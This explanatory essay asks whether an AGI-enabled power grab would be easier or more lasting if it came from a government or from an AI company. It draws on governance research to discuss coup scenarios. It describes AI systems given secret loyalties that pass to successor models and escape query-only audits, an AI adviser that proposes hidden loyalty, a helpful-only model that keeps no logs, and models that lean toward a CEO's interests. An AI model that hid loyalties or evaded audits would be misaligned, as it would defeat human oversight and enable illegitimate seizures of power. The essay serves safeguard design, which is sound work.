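# When a government adds AGI to its police, military and legal powers: is a power grab easier or more lasting than one from inside an AI company?

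## What a government can do that an AI company cannot, and what the critics claim follows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. A centralised project of this kind would replace several competing labs with one programme that a government runs or closely directs.

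Some critics of a government AGI project argue that it invites a power grab, meaning that one person or a small group takes control of a state, or escapes its checks, without legitimate authority. A state can already arrest people, prosecute them, use armed force, spy under legal authority and rule by decree in an emergency, none of which an AI company can do. If the state also acquires AGI, its leader will have those powers and AGI together. Defenders of government projects reply that states have courts and elections, while the head of a company answers to far fewer people.

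### Five powers and their private substitutes

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, names four domains in which governments have exclusive powers: the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. To compare governments with AI companies, it helps to split law enforcement into arrest and prosecution, treat intelligence and surveillance together, and add emergency rule.

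The state can arrest people and hold them, and it needs police officers to make the arrests and jailers to guard the prisoners. A company's guards can remove someone from its premises, and its staff can close the person's account, but the company would be committing a crime if it locked up a critic.

A government can prosecute people and seek criminal penalties, including prison, but it needs a prosecutor willing to bring the charge and a court willing to hear it. A rich company can drain an opponent's savings with a civil lawsuit, but it cannot jail anyone.

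A government can use soldiers abroad and, under tighter legal conditions, at home, but officers have to pass the order down and soldiers have to act on it. Companies can hire guards and contractors, but only on a scale that the state tolerates. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how small groups could use AI to take over a country, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that building a private army today would take so many workers so long that the authorities would notice. A company whose factories were automated by advanced AI might build one quickly and in secret.

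Officials can legally intercept communications and compel third parties to hand over records, usually with a judge's approval in a democracy. Analysts, technicians and telephone company staff carry out this surveillance. Surveillance is the state power that an AI company comes closest to matching, because the company sees what its own users type, but it cannot legally force anyone else to hand over records.

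A government can suspend ordinary rules by emergency decree, for example to ban gatherings or send troops into a city without waiting for the legislature. Ministers, police and soldiers have to treat the decree as binding. A company has no real equivalent. It can rewrite its terms of service or cut customers off, but beyond that it must persuade officials to act for it. Davidson and colleagues see a particular danger in emergencies because a head of state could use one to bring AI systems into government quickly and with little oversight.

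In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked the actors he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. He considered their access to AI, the political power they start with and their record of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies last. The companies have the data centres, the best models, the most expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. The main thing they lack, he wrote, is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal for them to build, or at least very suspicious. He did think a company could use its products to manipulate its users on a massive scale.

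Amodei heads a lab, so he has an obvious interest in a ranking that puts labs at the bottom, but outsiders can check his reason for it, which is that labs lack a state apparatus. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more even-handed. In it he cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as times when companies captured the state or came to resemble one, and he doubts that AI can safely be left wholly to governments or wholly to companies.

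### The people who have to obey

Each of the five powers depends on people who can refuse, delay or leak. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers for military power, civil servants for administrative power and the workforce at large for economic power. One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had made it public and politically damaging.

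Delay is less visible than open refusal and probably more common. Forethought describes officials who "slow-roll" orders they consider unlawful, and says that South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 probably prevented something worse. Whistleblowers leak information. Tom Davidson, the coups report's lead author, describes a softer constraint in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. A leader who needs a broad coalition of helpers also needs a justification they can rally behind, and so can rarely grab power in an entirely brazen way.

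Rulers are also limited by how many people they have to carry out their orders. State capacity is how much of its legal authority a government has the staff, money and information to use, and most governments have more authority than capacity. Amodei thinks, for example, that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public, such as on a street corner, without violating the Constitution. Until now no agency could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. The government would gain this ability without any statute changing or any official disobeying.

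A minority of soldiers can stage a successful coup if the majority stands aside. Davidson and colleagues cite a coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and one in Ghana that ten soldiers carried out in 1981. Davidson's explanation, taken from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, is that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make the outcome look settled. They seize the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on the lack of visible opposition to convince other soldiers.

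So the check is largely that bystanders are prepared to intervene and everyone believes they will. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in a coup. By the same reasoning, he thinks a plotter who controlled a tenth of an automated force would have enough machines for a coup if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

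### Three ways in which AI could weaken that check

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when they wrote.

An AI system has singular loyalty when its builders openly make it obey one person or a small group above the law or the institution. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and Davidson told AXRP that programming them to do so might be completely legal under current American law. Preventing this is hard partly because leaders have legitimate authority, and a useful system has to follow most of their instructions. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, or when the system lacks the context to tell whether an order is lawful.

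An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but covertly serves someone else, like a human spy. Officials or foreign agents could try to plant one. The report treats the leaders of AI projects as the most likely culprits, because they control the process that produces the models. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to find.

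Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else can. A chief executive could justify it by citing productivity, and a head of state by citing national security. Forethought mentions a recent US executive order that will give parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That falls well short of exclusive access, since the lab that built the model has it even earlier. But short leads could come to matter if AI progress speeds up. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates.

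### Military coups, executive coups and backsliding

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to remove the government. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a sitting head of state removes the remaining limits on his or her power. In backsliding, people inside the political system remove checks on the government step by step, for example by packing the courts with loyalists or rewriting the electoral rules. Backsliding may stop halfway. If it is completed, the result is an executive coup, though observers often struggle to say which day it happened.

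Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups by soldiers and other elites between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Executive coups are a more realistic danger in those democracies. Davidson's main example on the AXRP podcast is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He also names Hungary as a recent case of backsliding.

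Only someone who holds executive office can carry out an executive coup, which has proved the most feasible way to seize power in established democracies. The head of an AI lab holds no such office and commands no troops, so a company acting alone cannot take this route. Its head would have to take over the state's forces, build a private force, or work through a politician.

### The argument in four steps

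The critics' case draws on several works, and its steps are as follows.

1. *The state already holds coercive powers that companies lack.* Forethought supplies the list of exclusive domains, and Amodei the claim that labs lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.
2. *People limit the use of those powers.* This is the central historical claim of Davidson and colleagues. Amodei makes it about autocracies, which need humans to carry out their orders and find that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".
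3. *AI can replace those people.* Davidson and colleagues expect it to become technically feasible to swap soldiers and civil servants for systems that obey one person. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.
4. *Therefore AI in state hands removes a limit on powers that already exist, while a company must first acquire such powers.* Forethought comes nearest to this conclusion, in a footnote.

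That footnote is more cautious than the fourth step. In it, Forethought grants that the same dynamic applies to companies, which have also needed a large human bureaucracy and lived with the friction and checks it brings. AI could free a chief executive from these just as it could free a president. Forethought still considers government a special case, and a more serious one, because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

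The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third, that AI weakens the human check, holds only if the new systems are more obedient than the people they replace. Davidson and colleagues do not expect slavish loyalty by default. They foresee pressure to make AI follow the law, above all in the military and in government, where scrutiny will be heaviest. A robot that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But they worry that leaders will push for obedience, that a crisis will rush deployment, and that the right behaviour is difficult to define. The third step is therefore a forecast about training and procurement decisions that are still open.

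The fourth step distinguishes too sharply between governments and AI companies. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a flawed chain of command, planting secret loyalties, hacking the machines, and building a new force in secret. The first three work only once the state's own military has deployed such systems. A company that could subvert those systems would not need its own army, because it could use the state's. Automating the armed forces therefore increases the danger from both governments and companies, and the head of state's advantage shrinks to having the right to command the machines, which a company would have to subvert.

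Much then depends on whether coercive power or the strongest AI is harder to obtain. The head of state has the advantage if it is coercive power, and the lab does if it is the strongest AI. The law may be slow to constrain the lab, since Davidson and colleagues note that antitrust cases often take many years and that a monopoly can be legal in the United States. A centralised project would combine coercive power with the strongest AI, and they add that some high-ranking officials would in effect become the executives of an AI project. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a government that absorbs the labs than against one that buys from several of them.

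People who would sooner trust the state can accept most of this and still disagree. A democratic state has a constitution, courts and elections, and many more people witness what it does. Amodei names some of the American legal limits: the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which protect speech, restrict searches and guarantee due process; the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of federal troops for domestic law enforcement; and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Nothing comparable restrains the head of a lab. Davidson and colleagues see no significant obstacle to an executive who wants to automate AI development and so remove the engineers who might have objected. An official who wanted the army's robots to answer to one person would have to get the plan past lawyers, procurement officers, legislators and the press. Critics answer that much of this scrutiny stops where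 classified work begins, and Forethought does report that legislatures often lack the access and the capacity to oversee such work. That reduces the state's advantage in restraint but doesn't cancel it, since labs also keep secrets and have no opposition party.

### Ease and durability

Both sides tend to confuse how easy a power grab is with how durable it is. Ease is how likely an attempt is to succeed and how many people must cooperate in it. Durability is how hard a successful power grab is to reverse. A power grab can have one without the other. In another Ghanaian case that Davidson described to AXRP, officers took power but later handed it back to a more democratic government, because discontent was so widespread that they could not make the country work. Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule, by contrast, involved years of struggle between the executive and its opponents.

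AI could make a power grab last longer by a different mechanism from the one that makes it easier. The Ghanaian officers gave way because they needed the rest of society. A ruler with enough capable AI could replace strikers, uncooperative officials and eventually even close allies, and Davidson and colleagues think this ruler might stay in power indefinitely. They add that governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might too.

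How long a power grab lasts would depend partly on the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if the new rulers control only one country, outsiders could still prevent them from locking in their rule. Amodei is more pessimistic. He can imagine several powers, each with its own advanced AI, that cannot defeat one another but can each repress their own population.

None of these mechanisms depends on where the ruler came from. A chief executive who had taken over a state would command the same police, prosecutors, soldiers, intelligence agencies and emergency powers as a president who had seized power. The four-step argument is about how someone takes power, so it supports a claim about how easy a seizure would be, but by itself it gives no reason to think that a seizure by a head of state would last longer. The critics need a further argument for that, most likely one based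 on legal continuity. A president who dismantles checks one at a time keeps the courts open and the civil service working, and may never give opponents a clear moment to resist, whereas a company boss who displaced the government would give them one immediately. But continuity also preserves elections, term limits and judges, which opponents can use to remove the president later, and a usurper from outside the state would have no reason to keep any of them.

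## A head of state with an AGI agency: the executive coup scenario

Davidson and colleagues use a one-paragraph scenario to illustrate how AI could assist an executive coup. In it, a president dismantles checks on his power one at a time. He puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency and keeps exclusive use of its systems. His party wins elections by landslides. He spies on the population, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack that lets him declare an emergency. Finally, he dissolves the legislature. The scenario involves no robot soldiers. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is.

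### The six steps

The head of state centralises AI development by using the government's defence powers over industry. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that a president who used the Act to monopolise computing power might effectively ban frontier training runs outside the government's project, without formally nationalising any lab. She adds that it is open to dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A government can also buy its own hardware. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.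 AI is the motive for centralising development, but the head of state doesn't need to use AI to do it. A company could try to eliminate its rivals by outspending them or lobbying for rules that hurt them, but it could not order them to hand over their chips.

He then reserves the agency's AI for himself, again citing national security, which gives him a very large staff. To estimate its size, Davidson and colleagues divide the computing power that the biggest AI company might own in 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by that of a human brain, which they put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI were by then as efficient as the brain, he would have between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. The chief executive of an AI company could reserve its AI for himself more easily, because no legislature would be asking for a share.

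The landslides require no coercive power. The AI writes finely tuned messages and runs targeted influence campaigns, and the head of state contributes a party and a place on the ballot. A company could run the same campaign for a friendly candidate, but it would depend on the winner's gratitude.

Surveillance and selective litigation differ because they rely on powers that only a government has. The president's agencies and lawyers already have the authority for this work, and the AI makes up for their lack of staff. A company would be limited to its own users' data and to civil suits.

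Next, the agency's AI systems attack critical infrastructure, and the head of state blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. He is well placed to shift the blame because the intelligence agencies that would investigate the attack answer to him. A company with equally capable AI could cause the same damage but would gain little from it, because it could not declare an emergency.

By the last step he has so much influence over public opinion, and faces so few working checks, that he meets no serious opposition when he replaces the legislature, an institution no company has, with a governing body of his own. Some officials who might have objected may already have lost their jobs to AI. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

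A company could therefore match the president in hoarding the best AI and running the election campaign. It could also launch the cyberattack, but not exploit it. The other three steps need a government. This supports the critics' claim that a power grab is easier from inside government, although a company with an ally in high office could get much of what it lacks from that ally. The scenario is weaker evidence that such a power grab would last longer, because when it ends, the ruler still depends on human police and soldiers, who could turn against him later.

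### What the scenario takes for granted

Davidson and colleagues describe AI that beats top human experts, for the same amount of computing, at skills such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They cite lab leaders who expected AGI within a few years and a 2023 survey of experts whose median dates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. The survey is old for this field, and a late arrival would only postpone the problem.

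A million extra campaign strategists might add little, even though a million extra researchers could speed up weapons design enormously. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how much better AI will be than humans at campaigning and political deal-making. The landslides may be the least certain step technically, and without them the president would face an opposition that could win the next election.

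The scenario also requires AI that obeys the president. Most of his requests would look lawful to a model, because the early stages of a coup resemble ordinary politics. Davidson and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying, and that some patterns of misuse would be visible only across many sessions. A model trained to follow the law might draft speeches and lawsuits for years and refuse only when he ordered an attack on his own country's power grid. To avoid that refusal, he could demand the kind of "helpful-only" model that lab employees already use, which has few safety guardrails.

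His rivals have to miss what he is doing or fail to stop it. Nobody could overlook the takeover of an entire industry, and Davidson and colleagues don't rely on secrecy at that stage. In a related scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let him go ahead. The rivals do have to miss who was really behind the cyberattack, which foreign governments and private security firms would also investigate. They are much more likely to miss it if nobody else has AI comparable to his. An opposition party with equally good strategic advice could also compete with him on equal terms in the election. So the plan depends heavily on the second step, in which he keeps the AI to himself.

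A plan with six steps can fail at any of them. If each step independently had a 70% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 12% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because each success makes the next more likely, and a leader could skip some of them. Venezuela's rulers, for example, dismantled its democracy without AI.

### When the law and the president disagree

Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario with an automated army. Tension with a rival power is rising, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is immense pressure to deploy them quickly. Engineers train the robots to obey the law and also to obey the head of state, but never settle which should prevail if his orders break the law. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out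 his illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

This scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the robots go into service. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If the military removes the operators, that legal check disappears unless engineers build a replacement.

Davidson and colleagues think militaries are unlikely to train robots specifically to take part in coups, and more likely to leave coups out of the training altogether. It may then be unclear beforehand what the robots would do. That uncertainty would deter a cautious leader, but a leader with exclusive access to strong AI could ask it which systems would go along and have it search for arguments to persuade the rest. A robot trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.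 It might also believe a false account of recent events, because it would have less context than a soldier.

In this scenario, the president's at least partly legitimate claim to obedience gives him an advantage over a chief executive, who has no such claim. The advantage is much smaller if he takes control of the robots by hacking. Davidson and colleagues imagine a centralised project in which a few senior officials, including the president, keep the most advanced cyber capabilities for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. His legal command of the forces does not help him do this. He succeeds because he is one of the few people with access to such capabilities, and the chief executive of a leading lab would have similar access.

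An automated army would also make his rule more durable, but it would do the same for a usurper from a company.

### Project Prometheus

The president is the victim in the third scenario. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which brings frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority. The government gives the project's head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him.

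As the project nears superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes the hidden loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems but find nothing, because the project's abilities are ahead of everyone else's. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks, all loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

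Reeves is a public official, but he acts as a disloyal lab executive would and uses none of the powers that set a government apart from a company. He never prosecutes anyone or declares an emergency, and he has no lawful command over troops. Public ownership even made it easier for him, because the government merged the rival labs whose engineers might have found the hidden loyalty and then relied on his project to equip its forces. A government that nationalises AI because it fears a chief executive would become too powerful could therefore give the same power to an official it appoints.

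Reeves doesn't set out to seize power. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible culprits begin with much more modest aims, and that some may believe a catastrophe will follow if they hold back. Limits on his authority might have stopped Reeves, but vetting candidates for ambition probably would not have.

### One project, fewer independent centres of power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had examined the effects of such a merger a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that centralisation would concentrate power in three ways. The project would have no Western competitors, so fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the US government. They expect any AGI lab to work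 closely with the government, but the president's attention is limited. If several labs shared that attention, each would remain fairly separate from the state. A single project would get much more of it, making the project and the government less independent of each other.

A private monopoly would share the first two problems, since it too would have no rivals and little reason to sell its best systems. But the government would still be a separate body with its own interests, and it could investigate the company or break it up. That outside check is weaker when the monopoly belongs to the government. This is the best argument that a state project would be more dangerous, and it would hold even if the people running both were equally trustworthy.

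Hadshar and Davidson accept that designers could limit the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. Congress could bar the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. But these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A government project that abandoned its own rules would have no rivals to lose customers to, unlike a lab that stopped selling good products. Hadshar and Davidson know of no plan that seems nearly robust enough to hold the project to its rules.

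That contrast is slightly overstated, because competition also depends on policy. One of their reasons for expecting several labs to survive is antitrust law, which a government can choose not to enforce. Their economic reason is stronger. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue equally and still cover their costs.

They call their work a rough research note and mainly conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they say they could easily be wrong. A single project might be the only way to stop China or others from stealing the models. Regulation might fail to restrain a reckless race among Western labs. China might not speed up in response to centralisation, in which case the American lead would grow.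 The danger of AI escaping human control might outweigh the danger of a dictator, though they doubt this and put the risk of escape below 10%. They also think that the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

By April 2025 the advice had hardened somewhat. Davidson and colleagues recommended that governments avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

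### Safeguards

The most direct remedy for the disobedience problem is law-following AI, which means training government systems to follow the law and not just their instructions. Forethought lists several open questions, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one. A narrower version would only forbid government AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

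Someone would also have to decide how the AI should interpret ambiguous laws. Davidson and colleagues consider three options and find a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers gain enormous power. If it predicts how a court would rule and defers completely, the court could stage a coup. Today soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but an army of deferential robots might not. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on an unforeseen loophole. They recommend testing the systems on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before deploying them. They also suggest the possibility of forbidding autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection.

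Buying from several suppliers would protect the military against someone like Reeves, because no single supplier could then subvert all of its systems. Davidson and colleagues add that if all the suppliers design their weapons with AI from the same project, that project can still corrupt everything they deliver.

A government could also limit how much force one person commands. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, so that a general would still have to give orders through people. Or large formations could need approval from several officials before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both arrangements restore some of the need for human cooperation that automation removes, so they respond most directly to the argument that this need limits a ruler's power.

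Logs would help outsiders notice what is going on. Forethought wants comprehensive records of how the government uses AI, with automatic alerts to a congressional committee or a court when a system behaves suspiciously. The companies that sell the models often can't do this monitoring themselves because their government contracts forbid them to keep any data. AI could be easier to audit than a civil servant, since it leaves a written trail that other AI systems can check. The scheme works only if the alerts reach someone the head of state doesn't control.

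Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions in a centralised project, such as whether to train a new model or expand an AI system's permissions. The board would also limit the use of AI to speed up the project's own research. Staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous. A separate division would plan for emergencies, including an internal power grab. In her report, she takes no position on whether centralisation is wise. Such a board might have stopped Reeves when he began replacing his researchers, if its members had better information than he wanted to give them.

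All of these measures have drawbacks. Forethought concedes that some rules could slow the adoption of AI, which matters if a less scrupulous rival country is adopting it quickly.

### Could a leader remove them?

A head of state determined to seize power would try to abolish these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but offer several replies.

A leader can't remove every safeguard alone. A government that buys AI from a company can't rewrite the terms of service by itself, and other powerful people who would lose access or information have reasons to resist. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that cost little and already work smoothly.

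They also point out that many people seize power only when an easy chance appears. A leader with no thought of a coup might ask an unrestricted superintelligent model how best to achieve his aims and be told to take over. Without such a model, he may never form the plan. Finally, leaders don't know who will be in a position to seize power in future, so even the powerful have an interest in restraints that bind everyone. The US Senate, for example, has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it.

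The point about opportunists is persuasive, because a safeguard can deter them without being unbreakable. The point about terms of service is weaker in the executive coup scenario. A president who has moved all AI development into his own agency no longer has an independent supplier, and the agency can rewrite its terms whenever he tells it to. Contractual safeguards would therefore have to be effective before centralisation, while there is still a separate company to contract with.

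### The Pentagon's directive and the defence bill

For now, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them, and it sets up a process for reviewing new weapons. Forethought warns that the government could rescind it at any point.

The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to buy far more of these weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. He has also told officials to look for regulations that hinder adopting technology and that the department could revise without Congress. The department could revise Directive 3000.09 this way, though officials may not choose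 to.

Congress may put the directive's review process into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise each system, intervene and shut it down. The systems would have to record how they select targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. The office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

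These rules are better suited to preventing accidents than coups. They would keep a human responsible for the use of force, but a president who personally ordered robots to surround the legislature would meet that requirement. The most important safeguard in that case would be a limit on how many weapons one person may command, and the Arms Control Association mentions no such limit. The targeting records could help investigators afterwards, provided some independent investigators remained.

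Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, so the provisions were not yet law. If the final bill omits them, they may well return, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text, as next in line to chair that committee. A statute would stop a defence secretary from unilaterally cancelling the review process, but a president whose party had just won a landslide could ask Congress to repeal it.

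## A chief executive with secretly loyal AI: the company scenario

A president who wants to remove the checks on his power has to do much of it in public, through statutes, decrees and appointments that his opponents can fight one at a time. The chief executive of a frontier lab could do most of the preparation inside his own company. This difference is the main reason some people consider a lab the more dangerous starting point.

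### The case against the lab

The head of the leading lab already has the best AI, while the president in the executive coup scenario must first take over an industry to keep it for himself. Davidson told AXRP that exclusive access is easier for a company, because a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get it. At present, many employees use a lab's strongest models for their work. Davidson and colleagues expect this to change once AI can do the research, which could leave a few executives in sole command of a huge automated workforce. When they wrote in April 2025, no law required a lab to disclose what its internal models could do.

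The lab also trains the systems that everyone else will use. A president who wants obedient robots has to persuade or compel somebody to build them, and that person learns what he wants, but a chief executive whose own AI builds them might not have to tell anyone.

Boards and shareholders are a weak check on a chief executive who seeks political power. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note its publisher describes as unfinished, points out that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power or has tested whether it can. By default, a lab would align its AGI either to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. The note predicts that aligning it to the chief executive would produce an autocracy. If the AGI were aligned to the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or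 ignore them once he had AGI. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society.

A chief executive might also believe he was acting in self-defence. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, the head of a fictional lab called OpenBrain fears that officials will panic and nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI for political ends. He wants a good future for humankind, and he also likes being in control. He would not dare ask his engineers to plant a secret loyalty, because the request might be treasonous. But an AI system already runs most of the company's software research, and he has a version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He discusses the idea with that version, so the engineers never get the chance to refuse.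 The threat of nationalisation is the government's strongest weapon against a lab, but it also tempts him to act.

### From one model to the next, and into the army

Davidson and colleagues describe how a secret loyalty could spread through a lab's models. A chief executive starts with AI systems that openly obey him, which he can justify as ordinary management. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. This is the hardest stage, because the remaining engineers or other AI models might notice and object. The new generation then does the research for its successors and passes the loyalty on. That should be much easier, since the systems running development are already loyal to him, though any people still overseeing the work could catch it.

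The loyalty can reach the armed forces even if the lab never sells a weapon. Defence contractors would use the leading lab's AI to design drones and command systems because they could not compete without it, and the AI could build the same loyalty, or a hidden flaw, into its designs. The military would test what it bought, but the compromise might have been introduced several generations earlier. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the crucial time to prevent it may come long before procurement. A lab with a large lead might also be the only organisation skilled enough to inspect its own products. Once in service, the machines would work normally until the chief executive gave an order. Reeves, the official in charge of Project Prometheus, used the same method from inside a government.

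Parts of this are already technically possible. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that researchers can train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that audits limited to querying the model miss them. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper ranks secret loyalties by what triggers them, from one narrow cue to the model's own continuous reading of its situation, and by what they do, from one fixed action to whatever the model judges best. A coup would probably need a system near the upper end of both scales, able to recognise an opportunity and decide how to use it.

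Auditors do better with more access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could examine a model's training data found the objective its makers had hidden, while a team that could only question the model did not. A government can require that kind of access by law or as a condition of a contract. A lab can make tampering harder by giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review the code.

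Some commercial models may already favour particular people. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this is very different from helping that person take over a country.

A slight bias towards the boss may even appear without anyone planting it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models from eight labs the same facts about a company's investment, told them all to be objective, and varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if short-term profit reached a target, and cutting the investment would raise that profit. When profit was about to fall just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared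 with an extra 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor.

That gap is only marginally significant, three of the eight models showed no significant shift towards the chief executive's bonus, and most of the models were small or older. Willingness to help a chief executive get a bonus is also weak evidence of willingness to help him commit treason. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that an AI workforce reporting to a chief executive might favour his interests even if he has not tampered with it.

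Davidson gave AXRP several reasons why the plan might fail. He expects an army to have hundreds of specialised systems interacting in complicated ways, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot, and it might be very hard to make all of them ultimately loyal to one person. Contractors' staff, or weaker AI systems that the lab had not corrupted, could notice flaws in the designs. The armed forces already worry about Chinese spies inside the labs and would be looking for this kind of sabotage. Someone might also discover the loyalty years later with a better test. The chief executive might be unable to tell in advance whether he would be caught, whereas a president who claims a legal reason for each step has no comparable secret to protect.

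### A robot workforce that becomes an army

The second route doesn't require the state's army to have any AI. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that fully automates its AI research, then other office work and finally physical labour. It replaces all its employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. Trillions of dollars in revenue and investment pay for factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make a swarm of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands more drones patrol the capital.

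The factories are legal and visible, and only the final conversion to weapons needs to be fast and secret, so Davidson and colleagues find this version more plausible than one in which a chief executive secretly builds an army from the start. They compare it to Britain's lead in the industrial revolution, which helped it make military conquests around the world. But thousands of firms shared Britain's industrial power and many people operated its machines, while one person might control an automated industrial base.

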